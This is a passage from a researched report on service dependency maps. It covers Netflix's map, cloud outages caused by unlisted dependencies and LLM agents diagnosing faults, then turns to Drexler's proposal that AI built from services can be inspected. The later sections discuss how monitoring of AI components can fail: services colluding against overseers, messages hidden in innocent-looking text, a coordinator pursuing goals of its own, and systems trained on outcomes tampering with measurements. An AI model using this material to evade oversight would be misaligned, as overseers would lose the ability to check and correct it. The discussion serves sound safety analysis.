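The recording software covers only TCP, which carries most calls between services, so it misses exchanges over UDP, including most DNS lookups. Long-lived connections like Storefront's appear only after they close. Netflix also can't run its software on load balancers or other Amazon equipment, so it identifies load balancers from the older stream of announcements. It considers this safe because their addresses rarely change. Some connections still can't be identified.

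The monitoring company Datadog has also lost network data under load, according to a Linux Foundation account. Its software once had to limit how fast it read address translations, the records that link a connection's visible address to its real one. When it reached the limit, it dropped some records, which made it harder to match addresses to the right machines and containers (isolated environments in which programs run). Datadog later moved this work to eBPF.

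Even perfect recording would miss the link between two services that communicate through a queue, and any backup that no service has used yet. Jain and colleagues contrast the map's "actual runtime connections" with theoretical dependencies from configuration files, but services may rely on one of those theoretical dependencies in the next outage.

The map also drops old dependencies. When a service stops calling another, the arrow "fades", but Netflix doesn't say in the post how soon. As at Uber, there is a trade-off between losing rare dependencies and keeping dead ones. Netflix reduces the problem by storing the map's history, so engineers can look up which dependencies existed at an earlier time. This helps them compare the map before and after an incident began, but it's less useful for finding a call that last happened on an unknown date.

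Jain and colleagues give no precision or recall for the map, for any of its three sources or for the step that resolves intermediaries, and they don't say how many arrows the map has. The Zuul test is the only published check, and it covers one service and one kind of error. Outsiders can't estimate these figures from similar systems, since InfoQ found nobody else publishing about such a map in this much detail.

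### Is an incomplete map worse than none?

The Netflix engineers concluded from their earlier attempts that incomplete or incorrect dependency data is "worse than no information", because it leads people to wrong conclusions during incidents. Taken literally, this would count against their own map, which leaves some connections unnamed and relies on partial records for two of its three sources.

An incomplete list is most dangerous when people believe it is complete. Without the shop's outdated diagram, for example, the engineer who thought browsing was safe when Accounts failed might have checked. But someone warning the teams that use Accounts is better off with four of the five names than with none, if they also send a general announcement.

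Netflix's teams use the map for both kinds of question. Before maintenance, they look up which services they will affect and whom to notify, so if an arrow is missing, a team gets no warning. One group uses the map to check that everything the company's live broadcasts depend on has a suitable reliability rating. A missing arrow could leave a service with a poor rating unnoticed, whereas a false one would only add an unnecessary service to the check. Both uses favour recall, which the union provides. But Jain and colleagues tell engineers that they "can trust what they see", and without an error rate it's hard to know how much they should trust the map.

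### The plan for an AI agent

As of May 2026, Netflix planned to give the map to an AI agent that would search it continuously, connect failures in different services and suggest the likely cause. By then, Renzo Sanchez-Silva, who helped build the map, and his colleague Prasanna Vijayanathan had also presented a broader knowledge graph, whose sources include alerts, logs and Slack messages. It stores each fact in three parts, such as an incident, the word "affects" and the name of a service.

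*Ontology‐Driven Observability* (Vijayanathan and Sanchez-Silva, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude models with such graphs to sort alerts and find causes. The longer-term aim is a system that repairs itself. In November, InfoQ's *Netflix Turns Operational Data into a Knowledge Graph for AI-Driven Observability* (2026) still described the knowledge graph as under development.

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well ten combinations of agent software and language model could diagnose the same 500 faults, for a total of 5,000 runs. The faults were introduced deliberately into Train Ticket, the demonstration system that researchers also use to test code-analysis tools. The agents could search its traces, logs and metrics.

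The agent programs named the right service in 42.6% to 90.0% of cases. The four general-purpose programs all beat the five that researchers had designed for diagnosing faults, apparently because they were free to keep searching as new evidence came in. The choice of model also mattered. With the same agent program, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus scored 79.2% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.0%. Both models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may well do better.

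The agents were worse at explaining how a fault had spread. Each had to draw the path from the faulty service to the one that raised the alarm, and the researchers scored the services and the arrows separately. Even in runs that named the right faulty service, the average F1 never exceeded 0.67 for arrows, while it reached 0.83 for services. Switching from Qwen to Sonnet barely changed either figure. So an agent can identify the cause correctly and still give an engineer a partly wrong account of what else is affected.

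Most combinations of agent and model had more trouble with longer paths. Claude Code running on Qwen found 89.5% of faults two steps from the alarm but 57.1% of those five steps away. Sonnet's results did not decline steadily with distance. The five-step results may be unreliable because the published percentages suggest that the group had only 21 cases.

Lu and colleagues also read all 154 failed runs of the highest-scoring agent program. In 68% of Qwen's failures and 54% of Sonnet's, the agent claimed that a fault had passed between two services without checking the traces of calls between them. A ready-made map like Netflix's should help, since the agent could look up whether one service calls the other, but it would not show whether the fault had passed between them. A false arrow, like the one from Catalogue to Payments, could even make a wrong explanation look well supported.

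Another common mistake was treating missing data as a sign of health, which happened in 44% of Qwen's failures and 30% of Sonnet's. An agent that does this would be especially likely to go wrong where the map has gaps.

The researchers then added instructions and tools that made the agents survey the available data before starting and check their conclusions before answering. This improved accuracy in all fourteen combinations they tried on two other sets of faults, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. In the most thoroughly repeated test, which used ByteDance's Doubao model on 400 incidents, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%.

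### Diagnosis without the graph

Another approach is to diagnose faults without relying on the graph. Pham, Ha and colleagues (2026) point out in *TORAI* that most methods that combine traces, logs and metrics assume every service produces traces. A service that produces none is missing from the graph, so these methods may ignore its logs and metrics even when they contain clear signs of trouble.

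TORAI first measures how unusual each service's behaviour has become. For each measurement, it calculates

severity = max |x − μ| / σ,

where x is a value recorded during the failure, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from normal operation. If Payments normally takes 50 ms to respond, with a standard deviation of 5 ms, and slows to 90 ms, its severity is 8. The program groups services with similar severity, uses statistical tests of cause and effect to rank the suspects in each group, and combines the results into one list. It then picks out the measurements that best indicate what went wrong.

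Pham and colleagues tested TORAI on 270 failures in three demonstration systems, where it did better than nine other methods. They also tested it on ten real incidents at a large internet provider, and the true cause was among its first three suggestions every time. Ten cases are too few to establish near-perfect accuracy, because a method that succeeds 75% of the time would get all ten right about one time in 18.

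TORAI can find a fault in Payments without any traces from it, as long as Payments produces metrics or logs. When a whole source is missing, TORAI sets that source's severity to zero, the score that means it found nothing unusual. It therefore makes the same mistake as the language-model agents, treating a service with no records of any kind as healthy. Netflix's network records would at least show that such a service exists and which others connect to it. TORAI also doesn't produce a dependency graph, so engineers need another way to find out which services a suspected fault could reach.

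## Cloudflare and Amazon outages that revealed unlisted dependencies

An outage sometimes reveals a gap in a dependency map like Netflix's. If a service stops while all its listed dependencies are still running, the list is missing something. Cloudflare and Amazon publish detailed reports after large outages. These reports often explain what the failed service depended on, and sometimes whether anyone had known about the dependency. They can't show how common such gaps are, because an unlisted dependency that never fails doesn't lead to a report.

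### Cloudflare's Oregon data centre, November 2023

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. Its customers change their settings through the control plane, which is mainly a web dashboard and an API. The control plane ran in three data centres near Hillsboro, Oregon (Prince, 2023, *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*). Most critical services belonged to a high-availability cluster spread across all three, so that two sites could keep running without the third. The largest site, PDX-04, which belonged to a supplier called Flexential, also housed Cloudflare's main analytics systems and, by default, any service not yet moved to the cluster.

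At 08:50 UTC on 2 November, PDX-04 lost one of its feeds from the electricity grid, and Flexential started its generators without telling Cloudflare. At about 11:40 an electrical fault cut off the remaining feed and all ten generators. The backup batteries, which were supposed to last ten minutes, began to fail after four. Cloudflare learned of the problem at 11:44, when its routers at the site went offline.

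Most of the cluster kept running at the other two sites, but some of its services stopped because they needed the message queue Kafka or the analytics database ClickHouse, both of which ran only at PDX-04. At 13:40 Cloudflare decided to move a small part of the control plane to its backup sites in Europe. Most customers could work normally by 17:57, but the last services did not return until 04:25 on 4 November.

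Cloudflare had tested the cluster beforehand, but Kafka and ClickHouse were running in every test:

| What Cloudflare switched off | Were Kafka and ClickHouse running? |
|---|---|
| Either of the other two sites | yes |
| Both of the other sites together | yes |
| The cluster's machines at PDX-04 | yes |
| All of PDX-04 | never tested |

Someone probably knew about these dependencies. Programmers know when a service they write sends messages to Kafka, and traces or network records could show the calls. Cloudflare had deliberately left its logging systems out of the cluster, reasoning that it could hold logs elsewhere until the site recovered. Prince calls the dependencies "non-obvious", but he also writes that the company had missed the importance of some of them, which suggests that people knew the facts but had not connected them.

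A service dependency graph shows which services depend on which others, but predicting the effect of losing a site also requires a list of where each service runs. If L(v) is the set of sites that run service v, losing site x stops v whenever L(v) = {x}, along with every service that can't work without v. *Worth Reading* (2023), a network engineer's commentary on Prince's report, argues that only a full disaster recovery test will uncover hidden dependencies. That seems too strong here, since searching the graph and the list of sites would have flagged both Kafka and ClickHouse. A test is still the more reliable way to learn which callers can work without them.

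Afterwards Cloudflare decided that every product on general release must run on the cluster, not depend on any single site, and have a tested recovery plan. The same site lost all power again on 26 March 2024. *Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024) reports that the dashboard and API were working again within seven minutes, without human intervention. Analytics stayed down until later that day because it still depended on the site, but this time the engineers had expected this outage.

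### A storage service with one supplier, June 2025

Cloudflare's Workers KV service stores settings, login details and other small pieces of data for customers and many of the company's own products. On 12 June 2025, about 90% of requests to it failed during an outage of nearly two and a half hours. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) explains that Cloudflare called the service "coreless" because it ran independently at each Cloudflare location. But any data without a local copy had to come from a central store, and part of that store ran on an outside cloud provider, which had failed.

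Their report lists the affected products one by one, and several had reached Workers KV through another product:

| What failed | What it needed |
|---|---|
| Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications | Workers KV, for its rules and users' identities |
| Password logins to Cloudflare's dashboard | Turnstile, which checks that visitors are human and itself needs Workers KV |
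| AutoRAG, a tool for searching documents with AI | Workers AI, which needs Workers KV |
| The emergency switch for disconnecting WARP, an app that routes a device's traffic through Cloudflare | Workers KV |

Cloudflare's engineers knew about the outside provider. Robinson and Trautmann write in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that Workers KV used to store its data with two providers and could run on either. Keeping the two copies consistent was difficult, so earlier in 2025 the company dropped one provider "with awareness of the increased risk profile". Cloudflare intended this to be temporary while it built its own storage.

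So the people responsible for Workers KV had considered the risk and accepted it. Neither report says whether the teams that relied on Workers KV had a say in the decision, or whether anyone had noticed that the WARP emergency switch would fail along with the service it was meant to help people bypass.

Workers KV became more fragile when it went from two providers to one, because it could previously run on either and now needs a particular one. A dependency graph would have been a poor guide to this change. The service would have gone from two outgoing arrows to one, which makes it look less dependent, and the arrows don't show whether a service needs both providers or either one.

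Cloudflare could not simply bring back the old provider, because it had dismantled the connection and the code no longer worked properly. Instead, it built a second store on its own machines and kept the outside provider as a backup that it hopes to remove eventually.

### Amazon's Virginia region, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from regional groups of data centres. Many AWS services in its Northern Virginia region store data in DynamoDB, an AWS database service. Late on 19 October 2025, one copy of the program that updates DynamoDB's DNS records applied an old set of addresses, and another copy deleted that set as out of date. This left DynamoDB's name with no addresses in that region, so nothing could open a new connection to DynamoDB there.

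AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened to the services that relied on it:

| Service | What it needed | Trouble in Virginia (Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Its DNS record | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am |
| EC2, which rents out virtual machines | DynamoDB, to keep track of the physical servers | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm |
| Network Load Balancer | Network settings for new virtual machines, which EC2 was late in supplying | 5:30 am to 2:09 pm |
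| Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand | DynamoDB, then load balancers and new virtual machines | 11:51 pm to 2:15 pm |
| Connect, for call centres | DynamoDB, then load balancers and Lambda | 11:56 pm to 1:20 pm |

AWS must have known about most of this chain already. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, which AWS wrote after an outage in September 2015, described the effects on other services that depended on the database. The repairs AWS announced in 2025 address the faulty DNS program and how the other services recover. They don't include making EC2 work without DynamoDB, so AWS appears to accept that dependency.

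Other dependencies look more like oversights. Redshift is an AWS service for analysing large amounts of data. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who signed in with a common type of AWS account could not run queries, because Redshift looked up their user groups through an interface in Virginia. AWS calls this a defect. A tool that read Redshift's code could have found the call, but customers did not have the code. A company that kept all its data in Frankfurt would have had no reason to list Virginia as a dependency. Some customers also had trouble signing in to the AWS management website in other regions.

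A dependency listed as optional may be optional for only some kinds of failure. AWS had designed its support website to move to another region in an emergency, which it did during the outage. The site was also designed to keep working if a system that holds account information stopped responding. Instead, that system responded with invalid data, and the website locked out legitimate customers.

### Calls made only at start-up or during repairs

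Some dependencies matter only when a service starts or when people are trying to fix it. Suppose the invented shop's Accounts service fetches its database password from a vault when it starts, then runs for three months. A graph of last month's calls would have no arrow from Accounts to the vault. Request traces are especially likely to miss this call even when it happens, because no customer's request caused it. Accounts keeps running if the vault fails on an ordinary day, but after a power cut it can't start until the vault is running.

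Frequent releases help only partly. If a team restarts Accounts every day, network monitoring has many chances to record its call to the vault, but the vault is already running each time. If the vault also needs Accounts to check the identity of the person unlocking it, the two can restart separately for years and then fail to start when both are down.

Cloudflare had to deal with the order of starting when power returned to PDX-04 in 2023. Its engineers didn't know what state the machines were in, so they rebuilt everything. They began with the servers that configure all the others, which took three hours. Each remaining server took between ten minutes and two hours, and although the team could rebuild many at once, some services had to wait for others. Prince and colleagues put the whole restart at roughly 72 hours, compared with 10 hours after the second power cut. (The original report's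 times give only about 41 hours for the entire outage, so the larger figure may include work done after services had returned.)

Redshift had a dependency of this kind on EC2. A running Redshift cluster needs no new virtual machines as long as it can renew its credentials. When the credentials expired during the outage, Redshift's software tried to replace the machines, but EC2 could not supply new ones. The last of these clusters came back about 25 hours after DynamoDB did.

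A graph of services leaves out the engineers who repair them, so it doesn't show what those engineers depend on. When a faulty configuration file disrupted Cloudflare's network on 18 November 2025, the dashboard mostly kept working, but Cloudflare reported that most users couldn't log in because the login page needed Turnstile. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that in this outage and another in December, the company's own security systems also kept engineers from the tools they needed, and circular dependencies slowed them down more.

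Hartman and Desai had publicly listed the login page's dependency on Turnstile five months earlier as the reason password logins failed in June, but the same failure happened again.

Cloudflare has since audited the tools that its engineers need in an emergency and created backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services. Cloudflare says more than 200 people practised the emergency procedures on 7 April 2026. The audit resembles the advice from Google's engineers to add rare calls to a list by hand.

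### Why the graph stops at the company's border

Every method of recovering a graph needs access that a supplier rarely gives. Static tools need the supplier's source code. A request may carry a trace ID to the supplier, but the supplier stores its spans, if it records any, in its own systems. Network records end at the address where the supplier receives requests. The supplier therefore appears in the customer's graph as a single node with no outgoing arrows, like a service that depends on nothing.

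The June 2025 outage spread across several companies. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, traced Cloudflare's trouble to Google Cloud. Optimizely, which sells software for running websites, relied on Cloudflare, so its customers were three steps away from the original fault. At 20:11 UTC, more than two hours after the outage began, Optimizely named Workers KV and that service's outside supplier on its status page, *Third Party vendor outage affecting DXP and Graph services* (2025). Cloudflare's engineers, who could see what the failing products had in common, had taken 14 minutes to identify Workers KV as the shared cause.

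Hidden suppliers are particularly dangerous when a company thinks it has a backup. Suppose the shop can take payments through either of two card processors, each of which is down 0.1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at the same time 0.0001% of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. But if half of each processor's downtime comes from a cloud region they both use, both are down at least 0.05% of the time, or more than four hours a year, and the shop's own dependency graph would look the same.

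Asking the supplier doesn't always help. After the 2023 power cut, Cloudflare learned that Flexential belonged to a programme that let the electricity company use Flexential's generators to supply the grid. Cloudflare could find no record that Flexential had told it about the programme. It asked whether the programme was active that day, but had received no answer when Prince published his report. Flexential's employees also said, unofficially, that the system controlling access to the building had no battery backup, which made it harder to reach the generators and restart them. Cloudflare could not have found that dependency in records of its network traffic.

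### Workday's recovery site, November 2026

A more recent outage at Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, came from a connection that should not have existed. On 13 November 2026, during weekly maintenance of Workday's separate disaster recovery site, some of the site's services "unexpectedly connected to Production databases", according to a company notice quoted in Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026). This left customers' data inconsistent, and Workday took the affected systems offline. It restored service about 18 hours later.

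Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, puts the number of affected companies at more than 10,000. That would be nearly all of the more than 11,500 customers Workday claims, but a spokesperson said the trouble affected two data centres. Workday has not said how many companies were affected. Kerravala also describes five other large outages from the same week. The known causes differed, and included an old software bug at Microsoft and overloaded routers at the US aviation authority.

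A list of everything that Workday's live services call would not have included this connection, because the live databases received it. Finding it would have required checking what else could reach those databases. Records of past traffic might not have shown it either, if the two sites had never connected before. Of the believed, exercised and permitted lists, only the permitted one would have included the connection, since the databases accepted it. An enforced list like Monzo's could have blocked it if the recovery services had different permissions from the live ones. That is hard to arrange, because a recovery site must closely copy the live system to be useful, and the copy may include addresses and passwords. Workday's notice does not explain how the connection was possible.

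## Drexler's claim that AI built from services can be inspected

Some AI researchers expect developers to build advanced AI out of many separate services, much as Monzo and Netflix build their software, and think people could oversee such a system more easily than a single powerful program. Eric Drexler gives the main statement of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He calls the proposal comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

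Drexler expected AI to consist of many systems, or services, that each do a limited job, such as translating a sentence, designing an aircraft or criticising another system's proposal. A service may call narrower services, just as Checkout calls Payments in the invented shop. Together they could do any task, including developing new services, but no single service would need to do everything. He was arguing against a picture common in AI safety research, in which one agent improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

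### Opaque parts with visible boundaries

Drexler argues that people can understand and control a large AI system by working at the boundaries between its services, even without understanding how each service works inside. Deep learning produces networks whose calculations are mostly incomprehensible, and he writes that "it would be unwise to assume pervasive transparency".

For example, developers can limit the information a service receives. A service can't pass on facts that it never had and can't infer, however the services encode their messages. Developers can also train a service alongside a tool that does some job efficiently, such as a physics simulator. Training then puts little pressure on the service to learn that job itself, so it calls the tool instead, and an overseer can see the call.

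Drexler also suggests a kind of "mind reading", in which overseers monitor which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. If it called one for making neurotoxins that could be put in food, the call might set off an alarm, even if nobody understood how the services worked.

### What people could monitor and what they will

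In his main passage on inspection, Drexler writes that developers can, "if we choose", monitor what passes between opaque components. He leaves it to the AI community to decide which controls to apply as circumstances arise, and he doesn't claim that any particular control will be enough. He also warns that developers can collapse the levels of a structured system, and that having the means of control doesn't prevent accidents or abuse.

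Drexler is more confident that AI will consist of services in the first place. Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), treats this forecast as central to the proposal. Shah explains that the proposal predicts how general intelligence will arrive from how AI progresses now, rather than assuming that a superintelligent agent will simply appear. But Drexler also recommends that developers keep to this path, and he thinks somebody will probably build a general-purpose agent unless others actively prevent it.

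Drexler comes closest to predicting inspection when he remarks that ordinary concerns about safety and reliability will lead developers to make their systems better understood. The history of microservices partly supports him. Uber, Meta and Netflix all paid for tools to see what their services were doing, but Netflix already had thousands of services when it built its current map of them.

### Plans that have to leave the planner

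By the time Drexler wrote *The Open Agency Model*, the systems that most resembled general intelligence were large language models, each of which could do many kinds of work. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), he acknowledges that the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated", but he thinks his abstract model still fits it quite well.

The open agency model divides a large project, such as building a factory, into roles. Some AI systems propose plans, and others criticise and compare them. Different systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. The planner has to hand its plan to another system, so the plan must exist as a message, whereas a single agent might keep its plan inside its network in a form nobody can read. Drexler therefore describes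 an open agency's plans as "externalized and interpretable".

Drexler qualifies this in a footnote. The systems that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it, but he says only that people may be able to as well, "with caveats". He adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". That is sensible advice, but it helps only if somebody follows it, and a planner's explanations may always seem good because they are accurate or only because they are persuasive.

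Drexler also warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", since one highly capable model could in principle fill every role. In the 2019 proposal, developers train a translation service to translate, so its name partly describes what it can do. In an open agency, the service labelled "critic" might be a general model that could plan or write software equally well, so its label describes only the task it was given.

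Drexler's recent essays still emphasise structure. One from June 2025, listed in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, argues that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that people can steer superintelligent capabilities through "structured workflows" and that "structured transparency enables verification". These are again claims about what is possible. Jack Clark, in Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), credits Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a group of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable agent. Even if Clark is right, that supports only Drexler's forecast about how AI would be structured.

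### Judging the steps instead of the result

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from the AI research organisation Ought, makes a related case for supervising how a system works. It distinguishes two ways of building AI. A process-based system divides a task into steps that people can understand, and people supervise each one. An outcome-based system learns by adjusting all its parts together to improve its final results.

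Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) applies the distinction to a program that answers questions by searching the web. Developers could train one network to turn questions into searches, another to pick out relevant passages and a third to write a summary, each from human examples of that step. Or they could train a single network on whether its answers are correct. As a compromise, they could keep the separate steps but let the program learn which searches lead to highly rated answers.

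Ought's researchers prefer supervising a system's process to supervising its results, because a system trained on results may learn to make them look good, for instance by tampering with whatever measures them. For some questions, such as the effects of a policy over 30 years, the results also come too late to train on. The researchers place Drexler's proposal in the middle of the spectrum between the two approaches. His services have clear roles in the larger system, but each learns its own job from results.

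They also explain how a system can still have separate parts after those parts have lost their meaning. MuZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, has three networks. The first turns the position on the board into an internal state, the second predicts the next state after a move, and the third estimates how good a state is and suggests moves. The developers trained all three together to win, so the numbers that pass between them need not represent anything a player would recognise, even though the second network looks like a model of the game. An inspector could record all of these numbers without knowing what they mean.

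### The argument in four premises

Drexler doesn't set out his case for inspection as a formal argument, but a fair reconstruction would be:

1. Each part of the system has a defined task.
2. The parts communicate through interfaces.
3. People can record that communication.
4. The record lets overseers know what the system does.

Drexler supports this claim by pointing to software engineering in general, where dividing large functions into smaller ones has made complex systems comprehensible, and he calls modern software services a model for how AI services will develop. Neither he nor the critics discussed below check that model against any company's records of its microservices, so the comparison here is this report's own.

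Running a program separately doesn't give it a defined task. At Meta, the web front end did many jobs under one service name, and the model-hosting platform used thousands of service names for a single job. Even a well-defined task can be a poor guide to how others use the service, as Google found when Google Pay came to depend on an internal Maps data store. For AI, the premise that each service has a defined task is reasonable if developers train each service for its own job. It fails if they train the parts together, as with MuZero, and it means much less if one general model fills every role.

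Software services also affect one another outside their interfaces, for instance through a shared database. AI services could do the same by sharing files or memory, or by learning from one another's output.

Such hidden links matter for Drexler's idea of controlling information. Let I(u) be the information that developers give directly to service u. Apart from what it can infer, the most that service v could come to know is

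K(v) = the union of I(u) over v itself and every service u from which a chain of messages can reach v.

This limit is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the messages. But replies carry information too, so in the invented shop some chain connects every service to every other, and the limit for each service is all the information in the shop. The limit becomes useful only if developers split the system into groups that can't communicate, or put a service between the groups that removes sensitive information. Even then, one unlisted connection between the groups, like the one at Workday, makes the limit wrong.

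Companies have had mixed success at recording the communication. Google and Uber trace only a sample of requests, Meta's traces often stop early, and many of Alibaba's contain contradictions. But these problems come from tracing overhead and inconsistent instrumentation, and developers of a new system could avoid some of them. A language model usually takes much longer to respond than a database, so recording every call to the model should add relatively little delay. This premise is probably the safest of the four as a claim about what people could do.

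The last premise is the weakest, because a record of which services call each other doesn't show what the calls mean. Some of Uber's core services store data for other teams without decoding it, so even a complete record of those services wouldn't explain the data. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, AI agents with access to traces, logs and metrics often identified the faulty service but got part of the path from it to the alarm wrong.

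In his neurotoxin example, Drexler tries to infer the purpose of calls from a list of them. This works only to the extent that the services are specialised. If a system sent one general model a request for a recipe and then a request for a poison, the graph would have the same arrow both times, and the overseer would have to read the messages to tell the requests apart.

There may be too many messages for people to read. A reader defending *The Open Agency Model* in its comments argued that deception would be risky for an AI system, because logs would record it and people would stop using any system they caught. The reader also thought that a plan for something like nanosurgery might run to terabytes of instructions, which only other AIs could check, and that querying enough of them would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. If so, people would rely on AIs to inspect the system and would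 have to decide how far to trust them.

### The comparison with a single network

To be an improvement, Drexler's proposal only has to make AI more legible than a single network that does the same work. An overseer could record that network's input, its output and the numbers in between, but mostly wouldn't know what the numbers meant. If three services do the work, the overseer has the same input and output, plus whatever the services send one another. Drexler argues that a complex task has parts in any case, so a single network has to reproduce them internally "while making its organization opaque".

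Developers can also test separate parts in ways they can't test a single network. They can test a vision service or a model of human preferences on its own, in many settings. They can run two competing services on the same problem, or have one look for faults in another's work. Ought's researchers add that an AI system is less able to hide extensive knowledge from people if it does less computing inside any one black box and keeps less of its working in a form people can't interpret.

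Building AI from services does make it easier to inspect, but how much easier depends on the details. If three general models replace one, each may be as hard to understand as the original, and an inspector can then read the messages between them but may not be able to tell how each model produced its messages. A single language model can also write out its reasoning as it works, although the text may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

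Overseeing AI services may not require a complete map either. Uber got through its January 2026 emergency without one because its engineers had concentrated on the dependencies that could stop a trip. People overseeing AI services could likewise start with the few services that could do serious harm, such as one that moves money or orders chemicals, and find everything that can call them.

For those services, a designer could use Monzo's method of blocking every call that isn't on a list. Drexler similarly suggests restricting which kinds of service a system can reach. Blocking unlisted calls is the best answer to the problem of dependencies missing from the graph, though the list would still need to cover chains of calls as well as calls between pairs of services.

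### Choosing a service at run time

AI services may not have a fixed list of services to call. Drexler describes a method in which software represents each task as a list of numbers q, and each available service as a list of numbers k. It then measures how closely they match:

similarity = (q · k) / (|q| |k|).

The result is close to 1 for a good match and around 0 for an unrelated service, and the software picks the best match. It could choose from a very large number of services. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million entries in milliseconds. If no service matches well, a development service could build a new one for the task. He expects systems to combine this matching with connections that developers fix in advance.

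If software matched tasks to services at run time, a caller's code would name only the matching software. A static tool couldn't find the destination in that code, because the destination would depend on how the caller described its task. Traces could record each choice after it was made, but rare tasks would keep adding dependencies to the graph. Services built on demand would also quickly make any graph out of date, as the short-lived machine-learning services did at Meta.

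An enforced list also becomes less informative. If 100 services can each choose among 10,000 others, the list has to permit all million pairs, whereas Monzo's list ruled out nearly every possible pair. A designer could keep the list informative by having each caller choose among a few approved services, but that would give up some of the flexibility that run-time matching is meant to provide.

### What a free-text message can carry

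An ordinary endpoint limits what a caller can send. Suppose the refund endpoint at Payments accepts an order number with a million possible values and an amount with 10,000. A request can then take 10¹⁰ forms, or about 33 bits of information.

Now suppose both services are language models, and Checkout writes its request in 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000²⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the request can carry up to about 2,660 bits. Sensible English uses far fewer of these sequences, but the message could still include a second request, a customer's address or an instruction meant to mislead Payments. The dependency graph has the same arrow from Checkout to Payments in every case, and an enforced list of callers would let all these messages through.

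People can read English, which is an advantage over MuZero's numbers. The harder problem is that two services might hide other messages in innocent-looking text. Drexler considers whether highly capable systems would collude against the people overseeing them and argues that developers can easily prevent it. Collusion is difficult when there are many systems with different training and opposing roles, when they keep no memory between tasks, and when a single honest critic can expose the rest.

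These conditions are reasonable, but dividing a system into services doesn't create them. Drexler says collusion is easier when the participants are similar. If copies of one model fill every role, they all have the same training, even if they appear on the map as separate services.

### Whether developers would keep the parts meaningful

Even if people could inspect such a system, developers might not build it. Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler. He agrees that AI services will probably be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But he thinks more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

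Ngo argues that requiring people to specify the roles and interfaces of an advanced AI's modules, or even to understand them, would be "very uncompetitive" with letting the system learn them, because people don't know the best way to divide up thinking. He doesn't dispute that such an AI may have modules. He gives the writing of his own comments as an example. He relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote, and he couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas would share that impression with a service for writing essays. He adds that if people didn't have to know each part's task, each lobe of the brain would count as a service.

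Drexler answers part of this in his report. He accepts that training a whole system on its results is powerful within a task, but he sees little to gain from training one system for unrelated tasks such as driving and witty conversation. A component trained in many settings may also cope better with rare events. For example, children seldom chase balls into the road but often chase them in playgrounds, so a model of human behaviour trained on both should help a self-driving car.

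Language models have since weakened the claim that one system would gain little from learning very different tasks. It is still unsettled whether a large project needs one model or several, and the open agency model allows for either because it separates roles rather than abilities. This preserves the structure, but an inspector can learn less from a service's name about what the service can do.

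Ngo also asks what would coordinate the services. A system that combines them for any new task would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into limited services as well, but they would then disagree again about whether the divided version could compete. A dependency graph would be least informative about the coordinator because, like Monzo's monitoring services, it would need permission to call almost everything, so the list of calls it may make would reveal very little about what it was doing.

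Competition could also remove people from the process. Ngo expects companies to drop chief executives who can't improve on what AI systems advise or do, and then perhaps to give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. A comment on *The Open Agency Model* adds that a system could drift in a bad direction even if every component behaved well, as companies full of decent people sometimes do, and that researchers need to analyse specific designs to find out whether they would. In his 2019 report, Drexler accepts the general point and calls for research on when linked services might start to behave like an agent.

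Ought's researchers prefer systems with understandable parts, but they expect strong pressure against them. Developers can almost always improve a system's score by adjusting all its parts together, and in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. They suggest that one component of a process-based system might protect it by evaluating every proposed change and rejecting those that blur the components' roles. They concede that this would protect only individual systems, and only if components with a role of their own can be distinguished fairly clearly from those without one.

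Microservices survived similar commercial pressure because separate services let teams release changes quickly. That gave companies a reason to keep the services separate, but not to keep them easy to understand. Ngo thinks Drexler's proposal is more valuable as a research agenda than as a forecast, and he recommends studying whether systems made of limited parts are safer or more dangerous than the alternatives.

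## Records of systems made of language-model agents

Developers already build AI systems from several agents, each a language model that works on a task in steps and calls tools or other agents. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes an everyday example, a feature that Anthropic added to its programming tool Claude Code in February 2026. A lead agent gives parts of a job to other agents, which research, write and debug code at the same time. Researchers can use records of such systems to test in practice Drexler's claim that people can oversee AI by watching what its parts send one another.

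### What one call record contains

OpenTelemetry, the open-source tracing standard, now has span types for creating an agent, calling an agent, calling a model and running a tool. As in other traces, the parent IDs show which agent called what.

Suppose the invented shop replaces its refund form with a lead agent, which can call one agent for Payments and another for Accounts. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the lead agent calls the Payments agent. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the span for that call could contain:

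| Field | When the software records it | Example |
|---|---|---|
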